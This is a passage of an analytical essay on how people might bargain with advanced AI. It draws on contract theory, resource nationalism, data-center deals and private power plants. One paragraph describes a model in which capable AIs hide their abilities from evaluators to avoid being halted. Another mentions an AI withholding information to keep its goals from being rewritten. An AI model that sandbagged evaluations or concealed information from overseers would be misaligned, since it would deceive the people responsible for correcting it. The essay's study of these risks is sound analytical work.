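In Vernon's account, a host state that had signed a poor contract could improve it later, once it had gained bargaining power. Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells argue in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* (2021) that investment treaties have made this much harder. Many let foreign companies bring claims against a government before international arbitrators, so a government that reopens a bad mining contract may have to pay large damages. It therefore has to get the contract right at the start.

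Suppose the host in the earlier mining example expected the mine to earn $200 million a year and accepted a fixed payment of $75 million. If the mine earned $400 million, the company would keep $325 million, and enforcing the contract would hold the host to its mistake. If the host had instead asked for 37.5 percent of earnings, it would have received the same $75 million on earnings of $200 million, but $150 million on earnings of $400 million. The host could have avoided the mistake without a better forecast by choosing a payment rule that depended less on the forecast.

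Contracts, as well as treaties, can be an obstacle to reopening terms. In *Reforming Investment Contracts*, Lago, Sarmiento and Nikièma (2026) note that recent reform has concentrated on treaties, and call for reform of contracts too. According to Altiorem's summary of their policy brief, contracts often contain their own arbitration clauses. These clauses were the basis of about 15 percent of the cases registered between 1973 and 2025 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the main forum for such claims. In 2025, 21 percent of cases relied on a contract for the government's consent to arbitration, up from 6 percent the year before. The figures show that investors use the protection they negotiated, but not how many of those contracts were bad.

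Investment treaties are evidence that early promises can bind a party whose power is rising. But the host states they bind still want the cooperation of other states and investors, and an AI population might have no outside parties whose cooperation it wants. Treaties also show what can go wrong when early promises do bind. People who gave AIs property rights or control of infrastructure before understanding the consequences would be in the same position as the officials who accepted the $75 million.

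### The gaps that law and custom fill

People often sign incomplete contracts without disaster, partly because they don't rely on the written terms alone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The worker is paid per box, and the contract has no term covering a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase anyway. Breaking it could lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or shame, so the worker treats the contract as if it included a rule against breaking things.

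A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock over a vase in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare its reward to an incomplete contract, because no designer can list everything that matters. They doubt that adding a rule to "avoid breaking things" would be adequate. The boxes might contain medical supplies that patients need urgently, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Human workers can usually tell which actions their community would punish, and they can ask a court or a lawyer in hard cases.

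To fill gaps in this way, an AI would have to predict what a community would consider wrong and give that judgment weight in its decisions. Prediction is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because today's language models have learned a great deal about human customs from human writing. It is harder to ensure that an AI gives the judgment weight. Human workers behave well partly because others can fire, sue or shun them, and these penalties would do less to deter an AI that no longer needed people.

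This makes it riskier to leave gaps in an agreement with AI than in an agreement between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge decide. But renegotiation favors whoever is stronger at the time, and a judge is useful only if both sides will obey the ruling.

They also warn that the first contract becomes the baseline for bargaining over the next one. If a provisional agreement binds people to give AI 40 units, AI can insist on at least 40 in any replacement. An AI that expects its goals to be rewritten might also withhold information to keep them. A provisional agreement can therefore be hard to leave. But if its terms bind AI too, they also guarantee people a minimum in later bargaining.

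### Signing now or waiting

People who sign early get a larger share of what may be a worse agreement. Let s₀ be the share they could get today and V₀ the average total value of an agreement written with today's knowledge. Let s₁ and V₁ be the same quantities at a later date. People should sign now if s₀V₀ is more than s₁V₁, which is the same as saying that the fraction of their share they would lose by waiting, 1 − s₁/s₀, is more than the fraction of the later value they would give up by signing now, 1 − V₀/V₁.

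Suppose an agreement is worth 100 if its terms are suitable and 60 if they aren't. Terms fixed today have an even chance of being unsuitable, so the agreement is worth 80 on average, and people can get half of that. Each year of waiting halves the chance that the terms are unsuitable. The table shows what people receive on average if their share falls by 4, 8 or 15 percent of its previous level each year.

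| Years waited | Chance of a mistake | Average total value | People receive, 4% decline | People receive, 8% decline | People receive, 15% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 25% | 90 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 97.5 | 43.1 | 38.0 | 29.9 |

With a decline of 4 percent a year, people do best to wait two years before signing. At 8 percent they do best to wait one year, and at 15 percent to sign at once. Waiting the first year is worthwhile only if the decline is below about 11.1 percent a year (1 − 80/90). That threshold falls to about 5.3 percent for a second year and about 2.6 percent for a third, because there is less left to learn each year.

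The decline could also be sudden. If people's share stayed at half but they had a 12 percent chance each year of losing all their leverage, their average payoff from waiting one year would be 39.6. They would do slightly better to sign today, even if nothing seemed to be changing. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much there is to learn, how fast leverage falls, and whether it could fall suddenly.

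The example also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake after signing. Suppose the parties can replace unsuitable terms at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 30. People who signed for half would still have 30 even if AI took the entire gain from the correction, so signing today would still be worth 40 on average. If they got a third of the gain, signing today would be worth 45. The chance to revise terms helps early signers most, because they are the most likely to have made a mistake.

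Renegotiation can correct the original terms only if they stay in force while the two sides negotiate and the correction benefits AI. AI would have a reason to replace terms that wasted resources, but not terms that gave it too much. To correct those, people would need either a rule written in advance, such as a percentage that adjusts with output, or an arbitrator that AI could not ignore.

### Whether people could use what they learn

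The main reply to the case for waiting is that knowledge is of little use without leverage. If people's share has fallen to zero, they gain nothing from an agreement worth 100 rather than 80. For the same reason, Mohseni wants people to use the time their leverage gives them to build tools for verifying alignment and enforcing commitments.

People may also learn less by waiting than they expect. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI that expects people to halt it hides its ability if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch 60 percent of the AIs that hide, it will hide if it loses less than 4 by doing so. As long as such AIs are not too common, all of them hide, including the well-aligned ones, and tests reveal nothing about which AIs are highly capable. If people learned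 nothing by waiting, the average value in the table would stay at 80 while their share kept falling.

People would still learn from other evidence, such as AI's effects on wages, prices and scientific research. This could help them decide what to ask for, even if they couldn't tell from it how strong AI had become.

Waiting could also rule out the deals that Forethought favors, which depend on neither side knowing who will end up stronger. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's argument, suggests that such deals tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. But to guard against ignorance of what the terms will do, the summary recommends that signers have to show they understand the deal, stake only a limited fraction of their future resources, and be able to have the deal voided if it was clearly misconceived from the start.

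Forethought also mentions expiry dates as a way to make large agreements more modest. For people dealing with AI, an expiry date on the whole agreement could be dangerous, because it would force them to bargain again when they had less leverage, and because both sides, knowing the end date, might stop cooperating well before it. People would do better if their concessions, such as an AI's right to control a particular power grid, expired while their own minimum share continued. AI would presumably want something in return for such lopsided terms, and people could most easily get them while AI still needed their cooperation.

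## The view that the models name the wrong parties

The arguments so far treat people as one bargainer and AI as the other. But an AI with no aims of its own cannot refuse a deal or hold out for a better one. If AI stays a tool, the other bargainer is whoever owns or controls it, and workers and citizens lose leverage over companies and governments.

Mohseni accepts this as another way to read the model, in which the second party is the group that controls AI and α measures how much that group cares about everyone else. Mohseni adds that AI can remain a tool only if it is perfectly aligned with at least some group of people. The public could also lose its leverage over the owners of AI first, and the owners could later lose theirs over AI itself.

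### Why owners and governments might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or revolting. For example, a company short of engineers offers them free meals and does their laundry. A government that depends on taxes gains from good schools because educated workers earn more.

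Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. With a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $15,000. If AI reduces the increase in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000. The year of school is still worth more than it costs, but the government now loses $4,000 on it. Drago and Laine expect parents to keep wanting human teachers, but this does not reassure them, because they expect losses like this to remove the government's incentive to fund schools.

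In their chapter on capital, Drago and Laine explain why owners would gain the power that workers lose. Machines are easy to buy today, but talent is hard to buy because the best people are rare, hard to identify and often care more about their own projects than about pay. Anyone with enough chips could run a copy of the best AI researcher. Owners of capital could then buy results directly, and most people would lose their main source of power, their ability to do useful work. Drago and Laine think the best outcome on this path would be something like a much richer Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can rise by working.

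### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many of them neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, since oil runs out and workers are needed to pump it.

The record of oil states is mixed, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.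 Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and might put down uprisings with drones.

Norway did well for a different reason. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

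This supports fixing terms early, but the terms are between citizens and their own government. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens' needs. The paper overstates its evidence by listing Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths there.

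Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift toward the Norwegian and Saudi figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway shows that a government can depend heavily on such income and still treat its citizens well.

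### What an owner can decide

Who owns the AI matters so much because contracts are incomplete, and the owner of an asset decides about any use that the contract leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) call this power residual control and define ownership as having it. Suppose a publisher has paid a printer for one print run and then wants another. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether it happens. A printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets more of the profit from the second run.

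Ownership therefore raises the owner's disagreement payoff. Suppose an AI system earns 60 by itself and 100 with a skilled worker, who could earn 10 elsewhere. If a company owns the system and splits the joint gain of 30 equally with the worker, the company gets 75 and the worker gets 25. If the system improves until it earns 90 by itself but still 100 with the worker, there is no joint gain and the worker gets 10. A worker who owned the system and needed nothing from the company would get 100 in both cases.

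Ownership also affects what people do before they bargain. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give the example of a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only this customer will pay for, which makes the service worth 240. The parties can't write a contract for this in advance, so they bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine.

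If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's permission and the customer's money. The three split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 80 and loses 20 by training. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can find another skipper and so splits the 240 only with the customer. The chef then gets 120 and gains 20 by training.

Suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on learning the history of the local islands, which adds another 240 to the value of the trip.

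| Owner of the yacht | Chef gets from training | Skipper gets from training | Who trains | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 | 120 | Skipper only | 140 |
| Chef | 120 | 80 | Chef only | 140 |
| Customer | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

The customer should own the yacht, despite making no investment, because neither of the others can earn anything from their new skills without the customer. A doctor who spends a year learning to work with one hospital's AI system is in a position like the chef's. If an outside software company owns the system, the doctor may have to share the benefit with both the company and the hospital, and may decide not to learn it.

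Hart and Moore treat ownership as the right to keep others from using an asset. This gives an owner some control over people, because workers who will need the asset later have a reason to please its owner. If most jobs came to require AI, its owners could have this kind of control over most workers.

### Whether broad ownership would protect people

One remedy is to make everyone an owner. Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have AI systems aligned to them individually, so that they have some control over an economy that no longer needs their labor. In the example above, the worker who owned the AI system lost nothing as it learned to work alone.

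The protection depends on what people own. Hart and Moore distinguish control of an asset from a claim on its profits. A citizen who receives a yearly payment from a national AI fund has only the claim. She can't withhold the AI from anyone, so if the managers cut her payment, she has no more leverage over them than any other voter. Voting shares would give citizens control as a group. But shareholders usually hand this control to a board, so citizens would need to be able to act together to replace it.

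The deeper objection is that ownership needs an enforcer. Grossman and Hart exclude from an owner's rights anything that "the government or some other party" has taken by force. The paper *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* points out that the later theory implicitly assumes perfect enforcement of residual control. Leicht had a similar doubt about giving everyone a share of the world's computing power.

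If AI is a tool, the enforcer is a state, which may itself need its citizens less than before. If AI has its own aims, Mohseni argues, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. In either case, the shares have value only if the enforcer will protect them.

Broad ownership would still make it harder for people to lose their income unnoticed. Wages can fall to nothing without anyone breaking a rule, but to take away people's income from shares, somebody would have to seize the shares, tax them away or dilute them by issuing new ones. Voters could object to this while their votes still counted. They would also find it easier to get the shares while companies and governments still needed their work.

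### Suppliers who can be undercut

Even if AI has its own aims, "people" may be the wrong name for the other party. Mohseni shows that if AI can buy an input it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much AI depends on that input.

Suppose AI can produce nothing without technicians to maintain its power supply, but can produce 200 with them. Two groups of technicians could each do the whole job, and each could earn 20 doing something else. If there were only one group, it would split the gain of 180 evenly with AI and receive 110, which is 90 on top of its 20. With two groups, either would rather work for 21 than lose the job and earn 20, so they bid each other down to about 20. AI then keeps about 180, even though it can produce nothing without technicians.

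The technicians would do much better if they bargained together. One group would maintain the power supply while the other earned 20 elsewhere, for a total of 220. Their joint disagreement payoff is 40, so they would receive that plus half of the remaining 180, or 130 in all, and each group would get 65 instead of 20. An input gives its suppliers leverage only if it is a chokepoint, meaning the other side needs it and can get it from only one supplier or one united group.

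The result depends on one group being able to meet all of AI's needs. If AI needed both groups, neither could undercut the other. Owners of scarce chips may therefore do better than workers, because as long as AI has a use for every chip, it still needs other owners' chips after buying from one.

Some researchers want to govern AI by controlling chips and data centers. Mohseni agrees that this would preserve leverage over AI, but points out that the leverage would belong to whoever had that control. In one computed example, a small elite controls what AI depends on and stays above its pre-AI baseline until AI is almost fully independent, even if AI is not aligned at all. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, so they need a highly aligned AI much earlier to stay above their own baseline.

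Averages can hide this. If everyone began with the same income, and then a tenth of people's incomes rose to six times that amount while the rest fell by half, average income would rise by 5 percent. Mohseni's main model treats humanity as one bargainer, so it could show people as better off when most of them are worse off.

### A dispute over who may use an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies property-rights theory to the AI agents that people use inside their online accounts. For example, a shopper might want an agent to compare products and place orders on a retail website. The website's owner controls its servers, and the shopper may already place orders by hand, but it is unsettled whether she may have a machine do it for her. The three bargainers are the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform, not the agent itself.

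If the platform has the right to decide, it can hold up the user and the provider once they have adapted to the site, so they invest less. Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Suppose a legal right to use the agent would raise what the user and the provider can produce without the platform's cooperation from 0 to 6. Even if all three cooperate and the total stays the same, the user and the provider each get 1 more and the platform gets 2 less.

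If users had an unconditional right, the provider might do too little to prevent fraud or leaks of other people's messages, because it would pay the full cost of making its agent safer but get only a third of the benefit. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certifying agents. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could exclude agents that failed to meet the standard.

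In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, the three parties lose 19.5 percent of the best possible total when the platform decides, 17.5 percent when the user decides and 9.5 percent under certification. They chose the inputs to illustrate the theory, so these figures are not estimates for any real market.

In this simulation, moving the right to decide from the platform to the user raises the provider's investment only from 1.01 to 1.08, while the ideal is 1.89. Certification raises it to 1.96, but largely because the standard requires it, and the provider might need a subsidy to comply. Allocating the right well therefore helps less here than setting a good standard.

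### When the owner of AI has the sunk capital

The companies that own AI can also be the weaker party in a bargain. A company that builds a data center sinks its capital in one place, as Vernon's mining company did, and it needs land, permits, power and water from its hosts.

Suppose a data center would earn $100 million a year before local taxes and cost the surrounding county $5 million a year in roads and services. If several counties are equally suitable, they undercut one another, as the technicians did, until the company has to pay only about $5 million a year. Suppose also that, after building, the company could earn only $60 million a year by moving its servers elsewhere. The company and the county together then gain $35 million a year if it stays, and splitting that gain equally would raise the company's annual payment to $22.5 million.

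The early terms do seem to favor the companies. Hochard and Bogus, two resource economists in Wyoming, report in *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* (2026) that 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers. A briefing for the Utah Legislature notes that 22 of 27 subsidized data centers in Illinois created exactly 20 jobs, the legal minimum for the subsidy. Cheyenne LEADS, a group that promotes development in Wyoming's capital, estimates in *Data Center Facts* (2026) that Wyoming gave up $198 million in sales and use tax between 2010 and 2024. It compares this with what the data centers paid, including $48 million in tax on equipment and other movable property and $36 million in permit and development fees.

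Governments have begun to ask for more. According to Hochard and Bogus, lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states have introduced bills to change or tighten the incentives. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that Arizona has paused its tax exemption for three years and that New York's governor has temporarily stopped the construction of new data centers. A ban on new construction is a tougher opening position, but it does not show that a host can worsen the terms for a data center that already exists. A bill to change an incentive might show this if it covers existing sites.

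Wyoming is a better test because its data centers have been there longer. Microsoft has operated in Cheyenne since 2012, long enough for the city to have tried to reopen the terms. Hochard and Bogus describe no such attempt. Instead, Microsoft announced plans in April 2026 to buy about 3,200 more acres. The city's income from building permits had risen by 31 percent and its fees from electricity sales by 48 percent, partly because of data centers.

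A company that keeps expanding gives its host a reason to leave the old terms alone. The county in the example could gain $17.5 million a year by reopening them, but it would hold back if it expected to lose more than that when the company built its next projects elsewhere. Many servers also go out of date within a few years, so the company has to decide repeatedly whether to put new ones in the same place. A county that took over the building would not have the software or the customers that make it valuable. The host states Vernon described could learn to run a mine, but Cheyenne is unlikely to learn to run Microsoft's cloud business. Eden and colleagues gave similar reasons for expecting manufacturers to keep their original terms better than mining companies do.

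The host may have sunk capital too. If a data center closes, a utility that built power plants for it has to recover the cost from its other customers. AARP's *Will Data Centers Mean Higher Power Costs in Wyoming?* reports that the local utility, Black Hills Energy, introduced a special tariff in 2016 to prevent this. Under it, very large customers must supply or pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. In the original arrangement, the utility could also draw on Microsoft's backup generators when demand was high, which let it put off building new plants. Each side had something the other needed, so it was riskier for either to demand better terms.

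Expansion can also give the host new leverage. A column in The Blaze asks what will happen when Cheyenne's existing data centers need more power than their private substations can supply. A company would then have to negotiate for access to the main grid, with far more capital sunk in the site than when it arrived.

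## Whether host states and buyers reopened terms

All five views assume that a party that loses leverage will also lose the terms it negotiated unless something protects them. Business history provides many tests of this, because governments and large buyers have often been able to reopen a deal after the other side had sunk its money. They have often done so but seldom taken everything, and some investors with little leverage have done well.

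### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades, the standard example of hold-up was General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. Klein, Crawford and Alchian used it in the same 1978 article as the printing press example. In 1919, GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. Fisher wanted this promise because it was about to pay for equipment that suited only GM's cars. The contract set the price at Fisher's costs, excluding interest on the capital it invested, plus 17.6 percent.

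Buyers then switched from open cars to closed ones, and GM came to depend on Fisher. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher took advantage of the price formula, which rewarded it for spending on labor but not on machines. For example, a machine that cost $8 per body and saved $10 in wages would save $2 overall, but Fisher would pay the $8 and lose its $1.76 markup on those wages, leaving it $9.76 worse off. They also say Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. In 1926, GM bought the part of Fisher it did not already own, which on this account ended the hold-up.

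In 2000, three articles rejected this story. The economist Ronald Coase found no good evidence of a hold-up, and pointed out that GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919 and that Fisher did build plants near GM's. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber described the two companies' relations before the merger as trusting. They thought GM wanted to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and employ the Fisher brothers as executives. The sociologist Robert Freeland also thought GM wanted the brothers' talents, and argued that the merger made hold-up easier because GM then relied on people it could not replace. Klein replied that there had been a hold-up, but put more weight on Fisher's reluctance in the mid-1920s to pay for a new body plant that GM wanted in Flint.

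This dispute over whether Fisher exploited GM doesn't refute hold-up theory, since Fisher may well have been able to. But economists had cited the case for twenty years as proof that parties use such power when they have it, and it can't support that claim while historians studying the same few contracts disagree about what happened. Foreign investment provides many more cases.

### How often governments took over foreign firms

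Thomas and Worrall cite the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, who found that at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms in 76 developing countries had to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, or about 90 a year. Kobrin counted outright seizures, forced sales, takeovers outside the law, and renegotiations that ended in a transfer of ownership.

In countries that had forced out some foreign owners, the affected firms' book value was only 4.4 percent of the total stock of foreign-owned firms at the end of 1976, or 3.3 percent without agriculture. A much higher estimate is that governments took nearly 20 percent of all foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, but most of that was in Cuba after the revolution. Kobrin concluded that only a small minority of countries carried out mass takeovers for ideological reasons. The others used forced sales as one of several ways to gain more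 control over foreign companies.

A count of lost firms misses companies that kept their property but lost much of the income from it. Thomas and Worrall mention that Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil in several steps, from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982. A company that paid no other tax would have kept 55 percent of its taxable income in 1978 and 25 percent in 1982. These increases would not have added any oil company to Kobrin's count. The 4.4 percent is therefore a reasonable guide to how often investors lost their property, but a poor one to how often their terms got worse.

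After 1978, major expropriations stopped for about a decade. Some of the earlier ones had followed revolutions or independence, and both were rarer in the 1980s. Thomas and Worrall also suggest that a glut of raw materials made mines and oil fields less worth taking, and that governments that had seen how much a project could lose were more willing to share the risk with a foreign company. Companies had also begun to accept minority stakes and contracts that gave the host less income in the early years.

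It matters which of these explanations is right. If companies had learned to write better agreements, people could hope to do the same with AI, but if seizure had merely become less profitable, investors would have been safe only until prices rose again.

### Oil prices and political checks

Oil is a good industry for comparing these explanations because its price has a long public record and the seizure of an oil company is hard to miss. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized on the economics site VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002 and extended a list Kobrin had compiled.

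Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when their country had weaker political institutions. Institutions were measured by the limits on what the head of government could do and by the level of democracy. Comparing each country only with itself at other times gave the same result, so it doesn't merely reflect lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

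Their explanation starts from the same kind of self-enforcing agreement as Thomas and Worrall's, except that the agreement sometimes breaks. Suppose an oil field normally earns 10 a year, of which the government receives 3, and the government values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. If it seizes the field, it keeps all of this year's earnings but gets nothing later. In a normal year, it would gain 7 and lose future payments worth 27, so it leaves the company alone. If the oil price quadruples for a year, the government would gain 28 and lose only 27, so it seizes the field.

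Political checks matter because they make a government consider the country's longer-term interests. A ruler who valued next year's income at only 0.8 times this year's would value the future payments at 12, and would seize the field as soon as the price reached about 1.7 times its normal level.

A tax that rose with the oil price would be better for both sides than seizure, since foreign companies generally ran the fields more efficiently. But no court could hold the government to the tax schedule. VoxEU quotes a former head of BP as saying that every contract in oil exploration and production is renegotiated.

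These findings count against one version of Vernon's theory. If hosts reopened terms mainly because they had learned to run the fields, nationalizations should have continued as local engineers gained experience, but most came in the 1970s, when prices were high, and they almost disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s. The decline may be partly because governments had run out of companies to seize, but nationalizations returned when prices rose again. In 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned projects worth billions of dollars in Venezuela, and several other companies there gave up their controlling stakes to the state oil company. Learning may have determined which governments could take over a field, but the timing depended more on price.

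### Mixed results in manufacturing

By 1978, manufacturing accounted for about two-thirds of the foreign direct investment in developing countries, compared with an eighth for mining and oil. If the obsolescing bargain were a general law, it should appear in manufacturing too, but Thomas and Worrall report that a 1987 study of the sector by Kobrin cast doubt on whether it does.

By contrast, Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, found that the obsolescing bargain had taken effect in India. The study followed foreign manufacturers there for fifteen years after the government passed restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones. The foreign companies received some benefits from the government in exchange for giving up shares, so the fall in ownership overstates what they lost.

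Vachani also found that some factors known to affect how much of a subsidiary a company owned had a weaker or different effect on how much of that ownership it kept. An advantage that helps a party get good terms may not help it keep them. This is a problem for the advice that people should bargain while their leverage is high, unless they also ask for whatever will protect the terms afterwards.

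According to Thomas and Worrall, Bennett and Sharpe argued in 1979 that bargaining power in the Mexican car industry could shift over time toward the foreign companies rather than the host state. Local businesses came to depend on the foreign car makers and lobbied the government on their behalf. Vernon's model treats the host state as a single party that learns, but a real state contains people who would lose if it drove the foreign company out, and a successful investment creates more of them.

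The evidence from factories is much weaker than the evidence from oil fields. Thomas and Worrall expected their model to apply to manufacturing too, but acknowledged that strong opposing effects could outweigh the one they modeled.

### Private power plants in the 1990s

In the 1990s, many developing countries were short of electricity and invited private companies to build power plants. Under the usual contract, a state utility promised to buy the power for 15 to 25 years. These plants should have been very vulnerable to hold-up, because a company had to sink hundreds of millions of dollars before it could sell anything, and its only customer was often the state utility.

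Researchers at Stanford University studied how independent power plants had fared in ten countries, and colleagues in Cape Town added three more. Woodhouse (2005) reported in *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* that changes to the contracts were almost universal. Mexico was the only country where the government and utilities kept to the original terms throughout. The Philippines reopened 29 of its 35 contracts.

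Yet most of the investors did reasonably well. *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse 2006) rates 34 projects, counting three Turkish plants built together as one. Investors had positive outcomes in 22 cases, mixed outcomes in eight and negative outcomes in four. (One of the mixed cases, a Polish plant called Elcho, counts as negative elsewhere in the same document.) These figures are not a success rate for the industry, because the researchers chose projects for their variety and left out Indonesia and Pakistan, which had some of the worst disputes. The study included Argentina, where the government converted all infrastructure contracts from dollars to devalued pesos in 2002, but no projects there were rated.

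Investors could do well under altered contracts partly because governments often changed them for reasons other than opportunism. Most contracts obliged the utility to pay whether or not it needed the power, and many set the price in dollars. Egypt's first private plant had won its contract by offering electricity at 2.54 US cents per kilowatt-hour. When the Egyptian pound fell from 3.2 per dollar to about 6, the same price rose from 0.081 pounds to 0.152. Egypt kept paying, but utilities that had agreed to higher prices, or could not raise what they charged households, were in more trouble and asked for relief.

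Thailand changed its contracts in the companies' favor. The companies had agreed to be paid in baht, and faced ruin when the currency collapsed in 1997. The government could have held them to those terms, but it linked the payments to the dollar and took on much of the loss. The Philippine government kept paying through the Asian financial crisis, sometimes for plants that were producing nothing. When it later asked for concessions, investors still rated the country highly.

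Ryan (2018), in *Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency*, studied auctions for India's largest power projects and found that renegotiation was common after fuel costs changed. Well-connected companies deliberately left more of their bids exposed to the price of coal because they expected to renegotiate if it rose. The reopened terms favored the sellers, who had sunk their capital in the projects.

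Renegotiation is also common in projects that nobody would call expropriation. GI Hub, an organization that studies infrastructure, examined partnerships in which private companies build or run public facilities. Of those still operating, almost 20 percent had been renegotiated by their fourth year and 45 percent by their tenth. A changed contract is therefore weak evidence that the stronger party has exploited the weaker one, and judging whether it has requires looking at what each side ended up with.

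### What protected the power investors

Legal promises alone did not protect the power companies. In 2001, the utility in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu announced that it would pay five private plants 2.25 rupees per kilowatt-hour, less than any of their contracts required. It recorded the debt, which reached at least $150 million, but did not have the money to pay it. The government also refused to honor a state guarantee for Enron's Dabhol plant, India's best-known private power project.

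General measures of a country's legal quality were also poor predictors of how investors fared. Argentina and Malaysia scored well on some of them in the 1990s, but Woodhouse's first report said that investors in both had bad experiences, while those in Thailand and the Philippines did better than the scores suggested. The second report, however, found that Malaysia's contracts had probably survived unchanged. Institutions clearly mattered in the oil study, but Guriev and colleagues were explaining outright nationalization, which a strong legislature or court might block. A utility that can't pay its bills, by contrast, will ask for new terms under almost any constitution.

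Some plants did have arrangements that seem to have helped:

| Plant | What may have protected it | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Norte Fluminense, Brazil | Its owner also controlled the company that bought its power | Secure sales |
| Essar Power, India | It could also sell power to its owner's steel plant | One renegotiation, but still profitable |
| Shajiao C, China | A partner linked to the provincial government covered losses from price changes | Two foreign owners in turn sold at a profit |
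| Tsavo, Kenya | Its price was competitive, and the World Bank's private-investment arm was a part-owner | It resisted pressure to lower its price |
| IberAfrica, Kenya | It lowered its own charge in 2002 | A new 15-year contract, with a fixed charge 50 percent lower |
| Trakya, Turkey | It collected high payments for almost four years before the government tried to renegotiate | Profitable despite a threat of seizure |

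Essar had another use for its output, unlike the seller of the adapted machine. When the state utility bought little, the steel plant took the power, so Essar never depended entirely on the utility. Norte Fluminense relied on common ownership with its buyer, the remedy that Klein and colleagues expected newspapers to choose. This removed the conflict with the buyer but not with the public. At Termopernambuco, a similar Brazilian plant, consumers went to court over the price, and a judge cut the distributor's requested rate increase from 24.4 percent to 7.4 percent.

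A low price may have been the best protection against reopened terms. Turkey had two generations of private plants. The three later ones, built after competitive bidding, cost about $518,000 per megawatt, while Trakya, from the earlier generation, cost about $1.26 million. After the Turkish currency collapsed, the government threatened to cancel the earlier contracts but apparently not the later ones. Investors in both generations had sunk their capital in the same country and faced the same crisis. Under the theory of the obsolescing bargain, being newer should not have made the later plants safer, since they had barely begun to recover their costs. In Egypt and Mexico too, the contracts that survived had unusually low prices. But Mexico had no comparable economic shock, and its government had taken on risks that Woodhouse thought it might not be able to carry for long.

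A seller can protect itself by asking for a low price at the start, because the buyer then gains less by replacing it. IberAfrica did this by cutting its charge, and it still expected an average return of about 15 percent over its two contracts.

Timing also made a large difference, because investors who collect most of their gains early have less to lose when terms change. Poland had two private plants with 20-year contracts. One began operating in 2000 and received full payments for several years before the government proposed to cancel such contracts. The other, Elcho, began operating in 2004, the same week the government announced the cancellation, and its compensation was still in dispute two years later.

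Woodhouse also criticized the usual remedy of writing a tighter contract. Companies borrowed as much of a plant's cost as banks would allow, and the banks insisted on contracts that fixed every payment in advance. A heavily indebted owner could not easily accept a lower price in a bad year, so an adjustment that a less indebted owner could have absorbed became a crisis. Debt worsened the drawback of rigid terms that Hart and Moore described.

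### Barrick and Mali

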